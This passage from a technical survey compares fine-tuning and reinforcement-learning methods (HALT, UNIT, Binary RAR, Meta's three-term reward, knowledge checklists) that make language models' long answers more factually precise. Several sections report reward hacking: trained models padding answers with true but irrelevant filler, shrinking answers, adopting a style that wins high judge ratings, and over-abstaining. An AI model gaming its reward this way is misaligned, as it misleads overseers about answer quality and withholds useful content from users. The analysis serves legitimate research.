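The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on LFRQA, a set of long human-written answers on topics such as finance and biomedicine, sometimes adding LIMA. They measured factual precision on 500 biographies and on 500 subjects from WildHalu, a set of entities without Wikipedia pages. To measure informativeness, they had GPT-4o compare each model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on LIMA. GPT-4o was told to choose the more informative answer and ignore whether either was true, and a tie counted as half a win. The table shows the results for training on all of LFRQA without LIMA.

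| Model | Training answers | Biographies: precision / informativeness | WildHalu: precision / informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 50.2 / 15.6 | 73.8 / 18.8 |
| | UNIT-cut | 70.5 / 10.0 | 88.9 / 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Original | 49.6 / 47.5 | 80.6 / 39.9 |
| | UNIT-cut | 54.4 / 39.7 | 83.1 / 45.2 |

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with different amounts of LFRQA, with and without LIMA, for a total of 32 comparisons. Precision rose in all 32. Informativeness fell in all 16 with Llama but rose in 11 of the 16 with Qwen. Going from 10% to 100% of the original LFRQA data lowered Llama's precision on biographies from 56.5% to 50.2% but raised Qwen's from 41.1% to 49.6%. Wu and colleagues suggest that weaker models encounter more unfamiliar claims in the same data.

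The judge did not take truth into account, so invented details made an answer look more informative. Some of the informativeness Llama lost may therefore have been false detail, which is no loss to readers. The comparison with the original data also can't separate the effect of removing unfamiliar claims from that of training on less detailed answers.

UNIT-ref avoided the loss of detail, as intended. With the reflections removed, its answers did not differ significantly from those of ordinary fine-tuning in precision or informativeness. But the reflections were not very useful for finding errors. Wu and colleagues scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of false claims that the model flagged and the share of true claims that it left alone. Flagging at random would score 50%, and the models scored between 50% and 55% in the main comparisons. For example, a model that flagged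 30% of its false claims and 22% of its true ones would score 54%.

The models had learned to report their uncertainty to some extent. When Wu and colleagues judged these reports against measured uncertainty instead of truth, balanced accuracy was between 57% and 72%. But measured uncertainty predicted errors poorly. Using it to flag claims scored between 57% and 66%, even with the best threshold chosen after the fact.

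### Removing what the model gets wrong

An alternative is to build the training answers from the model's own attempts and check them against the facts. In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2025) first showed a pretrained model four example answers and asked it to answer each training question in the same style. They split each answer into fragments (claims in a biography or steps in a solution). A larger model, Llama3-405B, then compared the fragments with a reference answer or a Wikipedia article.

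HALT handles wrong fragments differently depending on whether the fragments build on one another. In a biography, it removes only the wrong ones. In a mathematical solution, one wrong step usually invalidates those after it, so HALT replaces the first error and everything that follows with "Unsure from here". The model then trains on the result.

To adjust how cautious the trained model becomes, Franzmeyer and colleagues sampled five attempts at each question and ranked them from least to most accurate. They then picked one for HALT to edit, using a setting of 40%, 60% or 80% to decide how far up the ranking to go. (Their formula picks the second, third or fourth attempt from the bottom, although elsewhere they describe the choice as the third, fourth or fifth.) A less accurate attempt leaves less material after editing, so the model learns to say less.

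In one of their examples, the question was how much of a rectangle a triangle with the same base and height fills. The training answer at 40% stopped after calculating the triangle's area. At 60%, it also gave the rectangle's area, and at 80% it reached the answer, one half. For Daniel the Stylite, a fifth-century saint, the training answer had one fact at 40% (the exact date of his death), three at 60% and four at 80%. None of the three versions included what he is known for, living on top of a pillar. The method keeps whatever is correct in the chosen attempt, whether or not it matters to the reader.

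Franzmeyer and colleagues tested four models on biographies, competition mathematics, medical questions and programming. They measured correctness, the fraction of fragments in a response that are correct, and completeness, the number of correct fragments divided by the number of fragments in a full answer. In all four domains, a lower setting increased correctness but reduced completeness. Adjusting the setting changed correctness by ±17% for Llama3-70B and ±12% for Llama3-8B.

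The most cautious setting, applied to a single Llama3-70B trained on all four domains, raised average correctness to 87%, compared with 51% for standard fine-tuning. Its completeness was 25%, which they describe as 53% of the standard model's, so the standard model's must have been about 47%. If a full answer has ten fragments, these averages correspond roughly to the following:

| Training | Correct fragments | Wrong fragments |
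|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| HALT, most cautious | 2.5 | 0.4 |

The model avoided almost two wrong fragments for every correct one it lost. With a reward of +1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one, its score rose from about 0.2 to 2.1 points per answer, but its F1, the harmonic mean of correctness and completeness, fell from about 0.49 to 0.39.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also compared the F1 scores of methods trained on one domain at a time. One comparison method trimmed answers at random, and another (IDK) taught the model either to answer in full or to abstain. These are the results for Llama3-70B.

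| Domain | Standard | Random trimming | All or nothing (IDK) | HALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.28 | **0.33** |
| Mathematics | **0.68** | 0.64 | 0.53 | **0.68** |
| Medical questions | 0.80 | **0.82** | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Programming | **0.44** | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.41 |

Random trimming is a control that shows whether a model benefits from learning which fragments to omit or merely from writing less. Learning which fragments to omit clearly mattered for biographies, but random trimming did just as well for medical questions, where the pretrained model already got 84% of fragments right. HALT scored higher than IDK in every domain, which suggests that it is better to let a model give part of an answer than to make it choose between a full answer and none.

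These scores count missing fragments against a model even if it could not have supplied them. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore calculated a second version, in which a complete answer has only as many fragments as the pretrained model got right when prompted. This version comes closer to measuring evasive caution, and HALT's advantage on it is much larger. HALT scored 0.68 on biographies, compared with 0.35 for standard fine-tuning, and 0.83 on programming, compared with 0.71. The number of fragments required is still only an estimate of how much the model knows, since it comes from one prompted answer.

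HALT works less well when the model has few correct fragments to keep. On the version of the score that counts a full answer, Google's Gemma-2-9B got 0.09 for biographies with HALT and 0.15 with standard fine-tuning. Only 6.4% of its biography fragments were correct before training, or about 0.6 per biography, so many of the training answers must have been almost empty after editing. Llama3-70B began with about three correct fragments per biography.

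A judge model also compared HALT at the middle setting with the original Llama3-70B on 578 prompts. Ignoring ties, HALT won 66.0% of the comparisons on biographies but only 41.8% on programming and 45.4% on each of mathematics and medicine. Most people have little use for a program that stops halfway, while a biography is still useful with a few facts missing.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tried labelling the doubtful fragments "Uncertain" instead of removing them, for readers who want the whole answer. The full answers were about as complete as those from standard fine-tuning, and the unlabelled parts were about as accurate as HALT's ordinary answers. This worked better than Wu and colleagues' reflections, perhaps because the training labels marked actual errors in the model's own attempts instead of unfamiliar claims in someone else's text. The tasks may also have been easier, since the labels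 covered everything after the first error. Franzmeyer and colleagues left out biographies, where a model could add an unlimited number of "uncertain" claims.

### Letting the user ask for a level of precision

HALT's setting is fixed once training ends, so a developer who wants three levels of caution needs three models. Gong and colleagues tried to train one model that adjusts to each request. The user asks for a biography and states a required precision, such as 90%, and the model should say as much as it can while meeting that requirement.

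The researchers built training answers for precision requirements from 10% to 100%. Mistral-7B, a small open model, wrote a biography, and GPT-4 split it into claims. Mistral-7B then judged whether each claim was true or false, and the researchers used the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence in the claim. If the biography's precision against Wikipedia was below the requirement, they removed claims one at a time, starting with the lowest confidence, until the rest met it. GPT-4 then joined the remaining claims into a paragraph.

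Suppose a biography has six claims, and the model is most confident in the first and least confident in the last. The third and sixth are false, so precision is 4/6, or 67%. Removing the sixth claim is enough to reach 80%, since four of the remaining five are true. To reach 100%, the procedure has to remove everything from the third claim on, including the true fourth and fifth claims, because the model is more confident in the false third claim than in either of them.

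Gong and colleagues left out an example if no set of claims met its requirement. Their 450 training subjects could have produced 4,500 examples, but they had only 3,302. The procedure therefore created no examples of the model declining a request it could not meet, although a cautious user would want it to decline.

The table shows the percentage of biographies that met each requirement, for 183 people who were not in the training data.

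| Method | 80% required | 90% required | 100% required |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stated requirement | 15.9 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Requirement in the prompt, no training | 14.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Requirement in the prompt, after training | 18.7 | 12.6 | 23.6 |

Before training, stating a requirement did not improve the results. After training, average precision rose with the requirement, so the model had learned to respond to it, but only 23.6% of biographies met a requirement of 100%.

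Compliance was higher at 100% than at 90%, which is strange because any answer with no errors also satisfies the weaker requirements. A user who needed 80% or 90% precision would have had a better chance of getting it by asking for 100%. Compliance may have been higher at 100% because the model wrote much shorter biographies, and an answer with few claims has fewer chances to contain an error.

The wording of the prompt may have contributed to the failures. It asked for information that the model deemed, for example, "80% confident", which sounds like a condition on each claim, but the test was whether 80% of the claims in the biography were true. These conditions can differ. In the six-claim example from the theory section, four claims are at least 80% likely to be true, but the first five together have an expected precision of about 85%. If errors are independent, an answer with those five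 claims would meet an 80% requirement about 85% of the time. A model can therefore comply often if it has enough claims that are almost certain to be true and can identify them, but Mistral-7B may have lacked both the claims and the ability to identify them.

Gong and colleagues also report that training improved the balance between precision and informativeness, but this result may depend on which of their two inconsistent definitions of informativeness is used. At equal precision, a biography with more claims also has more supported claims, so counting false claims doesn't change which biography ranks as more informative. Dividing by length could reverse the ranking, however, because a long biography can have many supported claims but few per sentence. They also acknowledge that the trained model's curve was close to the prompted model's. The clearest difference was at 100% precision, where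 only the trained model wrote any biographies without errors.

### Fixed or adjustable caution

A fixed compromise between accuracy and informativeness is the same for every user. UNIT-cut, for example, removes a quarter of the claims in its training data regardless of how much the model knows or how its answers will be used. Someone copying facts into an obituary gets the same model as someone drafting search questions, though the obituary writer needs a much more cautious one. Kalai and colleagues' argument for stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question applies here too.

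An adjustable model would serve both people better if it did what they asked, but Gong and colleagues' results are far from that. Someone who asks for 90% precision will probably trust the answer more, and can't tell that seven out of eight such answers fall short. In that case, an adjustable model does more harm than one with no control and a known error rate. Larger models might follow the requirement more closely, but Gong and colleagues have not tested this. The frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' 2026 work abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but still too little.

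HALT's settings had a more dependable effect, and a developer could use them to offer a cautious model for medical questions and a less cautious one for brainstorming. The developer would have to know in advance what each group of users needs, and train and test every version. Labelling doubtful claims avoids this because readers can decide which claims to use, but it only helps if the labels are accurate. The labels seem reasonably accurate for mathematics and programming, but in Wu and colleagues' results for biographies they were close to chance.

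For now, a few fixed settings with measured error rates are easier to justify than a scale from 0% to 100%. A developer who offers such a scale should publish how often answers meet each requested level, because more than 80% of answers can miss it even when the average rises with the number requested.

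## Experiments on long answers: rewards for detail, relevance and freedom from error

When a model learns from chosen examples, developers can inspect the answers before training begins. They can't do this with online reinforcement learning, so a model that finds a loophole in the score by chance will use it more often. To close the loopholes in factual precision, some researchers have tried adding separate terms for detail and relevance, while others have replaced precision with an all-or-nothing reward and relied on the KL penalty to keep the answers informative.

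An early method rewarded truth and informativeness separately. In *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024), the model being trained judged its own answers. It split each answer into statements, compared each statement with retrieved documents and rated how informative it was from 1 to 5. True statements earned points, and false or unverifiable ones lost them. Each sentence also earned a bonus that grew with the logarithm of its statements' total informativeness, so each further detail added less than the one before. The bonus was meant to stop the model from refusing most questions or answering very briefly, but it only partly worked. On biographies, Qwen2.5-7B's incorrect claims fell from 23.1 to 15.5 and its correct ones from 20.9 to 17.5, and its response rate fell from 73% to 59%. Llama-3.1-8B kept nearly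 all its correct claims (17.3, down from 17.6), and its response rate fell from 84% to 79%.

### A reward with three terms

Chen and colleagues at Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering, and scored only the final answer. If the answer makes T claims and F of them are supported, the reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × J

where J is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the untrained model's and 0 if it doesn't. The constants λ and μ set the weight of detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The judge is the untrained Llama itself, which first writes its own reply to the question and then decides which of the two is better.

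The reward includes a judge because the other two terms don't depend on the question. The reply about Leon Wildes, which turned from the attorney to immigration law in general, would score well on both. Suppose a direct answer has 6 supported claims out of 10 and the evasive one has 40 out of 42. With λ = 0.01, the first two terms give the direct answer 0.56 and the evasive one 0.97. If the judge prefers only the direct answer, that answer gains μ, which was 0.1 in the experiments, but the evasive one still scores much higher. The relevance term can therefore decide only between answers whose precision differs by less than about 10 percentage points. That may often be enough, because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt (four here), which may well have similar precision.

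Chen and colleagues used Llama 4 to generate about 7,000 training questions, such as how anti-reflective coatings work, modeled on examples from real users' conversations and from the part of LongFact not used for testing. They first fine-tuned the model on the most precise of its own answers to 3,000 of these questions. Averaged over six test sets, precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of answers of similar length, which kept it from writing much less. Precision rose to 67.8% and supported claims to 25.7, but GPT-4o, used as a judge, picked the resulting answers over the untrained model's only 37.8% of the time.

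The table shows what happened when they used GRPO instead of DPO, with different parts of the reward switched on.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | **74.5** | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
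| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | **54.4** |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | **44.2** | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Chen and colleagues chose precision and relevance, without the detail term, as their main model.

### Why rewarding precision made answers longer

The precision term alone raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0. This is surprising, because Chen and colleagues say in their introduction that optimising only for factuality taught the model to write much shorter and less detailed answers. None of the five rewards in the table had that effect.

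The extra 1 in the denominator may explain this, although Chen and colleagues describe it only as a way to avoid dividing by zero. It limits the reward for an answer with a single true claim to 0.5. The fine-tuned model's answers already earned about 0.54 on average, so cutting each one down to a single safe fact would have lowered the average reward.

Smoothing explains why the answers did not collapse, but it has little effect once they are long. If an answer has 30 supported claims out of 40, another true claim raises plain precision by 0.0061 and smoothed precision by 0.0064. The answers probably kept growing more because of the errors that remained. While an answer contains errors, adding a claim that is more likely to be true than its average claim raises the score on average, and the safest claims to add are often general ones. This would also explain the win rate of 43.5%. Chen and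 colleagues likewise suspect that some of the added facts were less relevant to the question.

Adding the detail term raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues examined the answers and found more general statements that were true but less pertinent. Making more claims would normally mean including less certain ones, which would lower precision, but filler of this kind can raise both precision and the number of supported claims.

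The size of the increase, eight supported claims in the average answer, is harder to explain. At λ = 0.01, doubling the number of supported claims adds only 0.007 to the reward, less than one extra percentage point of precision would. For the answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, the detail term only lowers how likely a new claim must be to be supported, for it to be worth adding, from 73% to 72%. The experiments also used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so it doesn't magnify small differences in reward. The table has one figure per reward and no measure of how much results vary between training runs, so some of this increase may be due to chance.

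### What the judge added

Adding the relevance term to the precision reward raised the win rate against the untrained model from 43.5% to 54.4%. Precision fell by 1.6 percentage points and answers had one fewer supported claim each, but these losses are small given that the judge now preferred the trained model's answers more often than not.

The comparison also helps to separate the effects of online training and the fuller reward, both of which Chen and colleagues credit for the main model's improvement over the DPO model. DPO used pairs chosen for precision and had a win rate of 37.8%. GRPO with precision alone reached 43.5%, and the relevance term added another 10.9 points. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from the judge rather than from online training, and using a judge to help choose the DPO pairs might have achieved some of it too.

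With all three terms, raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 increased supported claims from 32.8 to 44.2 with almost no change in precision, but the win rate fell from 51.8% to 45.7%. The extra detail made the answers less relevant, and a developer who looked only at precision and supported claims would have thought this the better model. Chen and colleagues recommend leaving the detail term out if readers want a direct answer, or giving it the smaller weight if they want some related information as well.

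The main model's win rate varied between the test sets. It was highest on LongFact, at 65.2%, and the questions in that set had served as a pattern for the training prompts. It was 59.8% on biographies and between 47.1% and 52.8% on the other four sets. On ordinary users' questions, the results suggest that the answers were about as good as before, with far fewer errors.

In one example, when asked about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York, the untrained model invented a figure for emergency visits and listed the philosopher W. V. O. Quine as one of the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model left out the number of visits and added the address. It also repeated the address and founding year, and included remarks that would be true of almost any large hospital, such as that Bellevue had adapted to advances in medical science.

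All of these results rely on automatic scoring. Chen and colleagues used different models to score answers in training and testing, which makes it less likely that the trained model merely learned one checker's quirks. But both checkers follow the VeriScore procedure, so a weakness in the procedure, such as passing vague claims more easily than specific ones, would raise both the reward and the test score. Chen and colleagues did not have people check the answers, and cite an estimated cost of $4 per answer.

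### Checking the whole answer at once

Chen, Asai and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, took the other approach. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR) is 1 if nothing in the answer contradicts the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise.

They prepared the evidence in advance. From a large collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, they selected prompts that called for factual answers. They searched Google using the reply from the original conversation, kept up to ten web pages per prompt and discarded prompts with fewer than three. During training, a keyword search picked the eight passages from these pages that best matched the new answer. Another model, Qwen3-32B, then read the prompt, the whole answer and the passages in one go and looked for contradictions. This made scoring two to four times faster than extracting and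 checking each claim.

Qwen3-32B is instructed not to count omissions as errors, and to accept information missing from the passages if it doesn't contradict them. This differs greatly from VeriScore, because most claims that VeriScore counts as unsupported are ones the search results neither confirm nor contradict. A model trained with Binary RAR therefore doesn't lose reward for a claim the passages don't cover, whether the claim is true but obscure or invented.

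The tests were stricter than the reward because they counted every unsupported claim as wrong. The hallucination rate below is the share of claims that were unsupported.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Biographies (%) | WildHalu (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 47.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the most precise answers | 75.3 | 46.5 |
| DPO | 66.9 | 39.8 |
| GRPO, quality rated by a judge model | 80.4 | 50.3 |
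| GRPO, VeriScore | 51.7 | 29.5 |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | **45.8** | **29.2** |

Training with a judge model's score as the only reward made hallucination worse. In one example, the judge's score rose by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale after the researchers corrected a factual error, while the answer's thoroughness affected the score much more.

On biographies, Binary RAR cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Unsupported claims therefore fell from 21.2 to 5.0. If the share of correct claims had stayed the same, the shorter biographies would have contained only about 4 correct claims, so the model had learned which claims to leave out. By comparison, HALT's most cautious setting lost one correct fragment for roughly every two wrong ones it avoided, although Franzmeyer and colleagues tested it on other models and tasks.

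The count doesn't show whether the 8.6 correct claims were as specific as the earlier 8.8, but some indirect evidence suggests that the answers had not become vague. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge compares a model's answers to everyday instructions with a fixed reference model's, the length-controlled win rate fell slightly, from 54.7% to 53.9%. However, few of those instructions ask for biographies.

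### Abstaining on short questions

Binary RAR has no separate score for abstention. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it receives the same reward of 1 as a correct answer. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested the effect on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. They instructed the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain.

Before training, Qwen3-8B answered 71.2% of the PopQA questions incorrectly, and 22.3% of the answers it attempted were correct. These figures imply that it attempted about 91.6% of the questions and answered 20.4% of the full set correctly. The untrained figures for GPQA come from the same calculation.

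| Test set | Training | Correct (%) | Abstaining (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | None | 20.4 | 8.4 | 71.2 |
| | Binary RAR | 18.0 | 55.2 | 26.8 |
| GPQA | None | 48.8 | 1.2 | 50.0 |
| | Binary RAR | 44.2 | 27.5 | 28.3 |

On PopQA, the model gave 2.4 percentage points fewer correct answers, a drop of about an eighth, and 44.4 points fewer wrong ones. Only about one in twenty of the extra abstentions replaced a correct answer, compared with more than one in five if the model had chosen at random which answers to withhold. On GPQA, about one in six replaced a correct answer, compared with one in two at random.

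Training had not removed the model's knowledge of the answers it withheld. When the researchers told it to guess instead of abstaining, it answered 20.6% of PopQA questions correctly, slightly more than the untrained model's 20.2% under the same instruction. It could therefore have correctly answered about 2.6% of the questions that it declined or got wrong when it was allowed to abstain. Some of these would have been lucky guesses, but the rest are cases of evasive caution in the strict sense.

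This result is better than the theory predicts, since full credit for abstaining favours abstention unless the model is certain. But the training prompts came from ordinary conversations, not trivia quizzes, and the model still got more than a quarter of PopQA questions wrong after training, so it had evidently stopped well short of maximising the reward.

### When the KL penalty is too weak

Chen, Asai and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to stop answers from being reduced to a single safe claim, and tested how strong the penalty has to be. With a coefficient of 0.001, the model earned its reward by giving very short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score dropped, but it stayed informative with a coefficient of 0.003.

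The paper doesn't name the model used for this test. It was probably Qwen3-4B, because the main experiments used a coefficient of 0.003 for that model and 0.001 for Qwen3-8B, which kept its AlpacaEval score. If so, a setting that works for one model can fail for a smaller one from the same family, and a developer would have to find the right value by trial and error.

In their ICML 2026 abstract, Chen, Asai and colleagues add a theoretical argument that the method makes answers with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of error-free ones. This is the KL-penalised optimum from the theory section, and it doesn't guarantee that answers stay as long. Suppose a model gives short answers 20% of the time and long ones 80% of the time, and that 70% of the short answers and 10% of the long ones are free of errors. If training removes every answer with errors and keeps the rest in their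 original proportions, 64% of the remaining answers will be short. A lay summary published with the abstract says that models can't exploit this reward by giving vaguer or shorter answers. That claim is too strong, because a model did so in their own test with the weaker penalty.

As another safeguard, they ended a training run if the score on any of their general tests, which included AlpacaEval, mathematics and programming, fell by more than 10%. Binary RAR's good results on those tests may therefore be partly due to when they stopped training. A developer who used the same reward but trained for longer might get different results.

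### Shrinking answers without a penalty

Wang and colleagues at Xiaomi and Peking University, whose experiment gave a credit of 0.1 for refusing short questions, used no KL penalty. They gave long answers a reward of 1 if the reference material supported every claim and 0 otherwise, and subtracted up to 0.2 for faulty formatting and up to 0.2 for low information density. An answer that was merely sufficient lost the full 0.2 for density, one with some extra detail lost 0.1, and a rich and comprehensive one lost nothing.

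The answers still got shorter. Wang and colleagues report the average number of claims per answer and the share that were correct. Multiplying the two gives the average number of supported claims per answer. In FACTS Grounding, models answer from a document supplied with the question.

| Model | Test set | Supported claims, before → after | Unsupported claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B | Biographies | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |
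| | LongFact | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |
| | FACTS Grounding | 12.1 → 5.1 | 2.1 → 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Biographies | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| | LongFact | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| | FACTS Grounding | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |

On biographies, where both models had been wrong most of the time, the training did far more good than harm. On the other two sets, at least 83% of the claims had been correct before training, and the models lost between two and four supported claims for each unsupported one they avoided. That is worthwhile only if an error does at least two to four times as much harm as a correct claim does good. The rule encourages such cuts because it treats an answer with twenty true claims and one false one as a complete failure. Deleting half the answer is an easy way to remove an error that the model can't locate.

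Before training, 38% of Qwen3-4B's LongFact answers had no errors. Answers averaged 22.6 claims, and if each claim had independently had about a 10% chance of being wrong, only 9% of answers would have had no errors. Errors therefore cluster in certain answers, so an all-or-nothing reward penalizes long answers less than the six-claim example suggests, though evidently still enough to shorten them.

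Besides the missing KL penalty, a stricter checker is probably another reason that these models lost more detail than Qwen3-8B did with Binary RAR. Wang and colleagues instructed their checker to be extremely strict and to treat a sentence as unsupported unless the checker could quote a passage that proved it. A model therefore lost the whole reward for a true statement that was missing from the reference material, whereas Binary RAR would not have penalized it. The models could best avoid this by saying less.

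### Three attempts to restore detail

Wang and colleagues describe the shrinking as reward hacking and tried three remedies. The first was the density penalty, which was already part of the reward that produced the table. The penalty is at most 0.2, which is small next to the full point lost for a single error. An extra claim that raised an answer from sufficient to comprehensive would be worth the risk only if it lowered the chance of a flawless answer by less than 20 percentage points. A model may need many extra claims to raise an answer that far.

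The second remedy resembles Meta's relevance term. A judge, told to ignore accuracy, compared the new answer with one from the model before reinforcement learning, and gave a reward of 1 if the new answer was more informative. The number of claims hardly increased. Wang and colleagues suggest that the old answers contained so many hallucinations that the judge kept preferring the shorter, more accurate new ones despite its instructions. If the judge prefers every new answer in a group, they all get the same bonus. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the bonus then has no effect on what the model learns.

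This result is consistent with Meta's. When Chen and colleagues added the relevance term to precision, supported claims went from 30.0 to 29.0, so there too the judge did not increase the amount of detail. It improved the choice of content instead. A developer who wants longer answers needs to give the model some other incentive.

For the third remedy, Wang and colleagues divided the number of claims in the new answer by the number in the old one, up to a maximum of 1. Answers became longer late in training, but accuracy was the lowest of the three remedies on biographies, LongFact and FACTS Grounding. The ratio counts false claims as well as true ones, which is a problem when the accuracy reward is all-or-nothing. Once an answer contains one error, it has lost that reward, so every further claim raises the ratio without further penalty, even if the claim is made up. Counting only supported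 claims, as Meta's detail term does, would stop rewarding made-up claims but would still reward filler.

Wang and colleagues conclude that none of the remedies resolves the conflict and that the choice should depend on whether an application needs accuracy or detail.

### Partial credit or all-or-nothing

Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that rewards which give partial credit are easier to exploit. As evidence, they trained the same models with VeriScore as the reward, a method they attribute to the Meta team. Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score fell from 54.7% to 42.2%, compared with 53.9% under Binary RAR, even though they had stopped this run at 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000 to protect scores on general tests. They found that the model had learned to add correct but irrelevant information and to replace informative details with trivially true statements. Qwen3-4B's score fell much less,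 from 41.7% to 38.4%.

However, that comparison didn't use the reward that Chen and colleagues at Meta recommend. The reward it used, as described, scores only how well the evidence supports the claims, with no term for relevance or detail. It is closest to the one in Meta's run with precision alone, where the win rate also fell below the untrained model's, to 43.5%. Meta added a relevance term to fix this, which raised the win rate to 54.4%. Both teams found that rewarding precision alone makes answers worse, but their results don't show whether Binary RAR is better than Meta's full reward.

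Three further tests by Chen, Asai and colleagues bear on why their reward did better:

- They gave 1 to any answer with a VeriScore above 0.5 and 0 to the rest. Answers still got worse on AlpacaEval. This reward is binary, but a model can still get past the threshold by adding filler.
- They rewarded the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict. The model responded with correct statements that were less relevant.
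- They had the same model that checks for contradictions rate factuality from 0 to 10. The trained model learned to write in a style that earned high ratings.

True filler raises the reward in the first two tests, but never under Binary RAR. This supports judging the answer as a whole rather than giving credit for the number or share of true claims. It is weaker evidence against partial credit in general, because none of the three tests included a term that depends on the question.

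Other teams' results don't favour all-or-nothing rewards so clearly. Wang and colleagues found that rewarding plain factual precision, instead of using their own reward, gave a marginally higher share of correct claims but little advantage at the level of whole answers. Wen and colleagues found that rewarding each statement worked better than giving a single total reward for the whole answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, average factual precision over three test sets was 66.8% with statement-level rewards and 65.1% with one reward per answer. The model also responded to fewer biography prompts with statement-level rewards (59%, compared with 65%), so the gain in precision came partly from declining more often.

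An all-or-nothing reward also gives a model less to learn from. If all sampled answers to a difficult question contain an error, they all earn 0, and GRPO can't favour an answer with one mistake over one with ten, as it could with partial credit. Chen, Asai and colleagues say they didn't combine their reward with DPO because of a related difficulty, since many prompts would have produced no usable pair.

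The rewards also suit different aims. On biographies, the main Meta model's supported claims rose from 10.3 to 14.8 while precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1%. Binary RAR kept the number of correct claims almost constant and removed most of the rest. The experiments used different starting models and checkers, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the pattern fits the formulas, since only Meta's reward can increase when an answer adds another true claim. If a model already writes enough but gets too much of it wrong, its developer has good reason to try Binary RAR, which is also simpler and takes less compute. Meta's reward is the better starting point if the model leaves out facts it could have stated correctly.

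Both methods rely on something other than the factual score to prevent empty answers. Meta's reward needs the judge, and Binary RAR needs a KL penalty of the right strength. Most of the evidence that each safeguard is sufficient comes from the team that proposed it. Amatya and colleagues later re-ran both rewards, providing a more independent test.

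## Experiments on long answers: checklists of what to include

A user who asks how to carry insulin on a flight needs to know that it should stay cool, must not freeze and belongs in hand luggage. An answer could make twenty true claims about how insulin works and mention none of this. Its factual precision would be 100% and its detail level 20, but its coverage would be zero. Amatya and colleagues list the failure to measure relevance to the prompt among the faults of current factuality metrics.

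A reward can account for points missing from an answer only if there is a list of what an answer to that question should include. Some researchers build the list from true statements the model itself has made, and others ask stronger models what a good answer should contain.

### Checklists drawn from the model's own answers

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, prepared a checklist for each of about 13,000 questions before training. They sampled eight answers per question from the starting model, extracted the claims and had another model compare each claim with Wikipedia. They kept the claims that Wikipedia supported, then removed duplicates and unimportant ones. For the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, this last step reduced the average number of true claims per question from 38 to 11.

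The starting model has therefore stated every item correctly at least once, so leaving one out comes close to evasive caution in the strict sense. The checklist also excludes facts that the model has never produced, since requiring them could teach it to invent facts. It is still an imperfect record of what the model knows, because a fact that appears in only one of eight answers may be a lucky guess, and the model may know facts that appear in none of them.

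During training, a small model marks each checklist item as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. If c items are consistent, x are contradicted and m are missing, the main part of the reward is

¼ × c/(c + x + m) + ¼ × c/(c + x) + ½ × (average truth score of all claims)

The first term measures coverage of the checklist. The second measures accuracy on the items the answer attempts, and is zero if it attempts none. The truth score covers everything else the answer says. It comes from a copy of the starting model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned to recognise whether Wikipedia had supported or refuted its own claims. This copy was right about 83% of the time on a balanced test. Because scoring requires no lookups during training, it took about 127 seconds per step, compared with 1,056 for a reward based on *FActScore*.

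Filler still raises this reward slightly. If an answer makes 20 claims with an average truth score of 0.9, adding an irrelevant claim with a score of 0.99 raises the reward by about 0.002. If the new claim is instead one of 11 checklist items, the coverage term adds another 0.023.

The table shows how different weights affect the 14-billion-parameter model. Recall is calculated as in F1@K, with K set to 32 for LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia pages, and to 64 for LongFact. For the win rate, GPT-4.1 compared the factuality and comprehensiveness of the trained model's answers with those of the untrained model's.

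| Weights: coverage / checklist accuracy / truth | LongWiki recall / precision (%) | LongFact recall / precision (%) | LongFact win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 66.1 / 43.5 | 61.4 / 68.5 | – |
| ⅓ / ⅔ / 0 | 67.8 / 42.4 | 72.9 / 67.2 | 95.0 |
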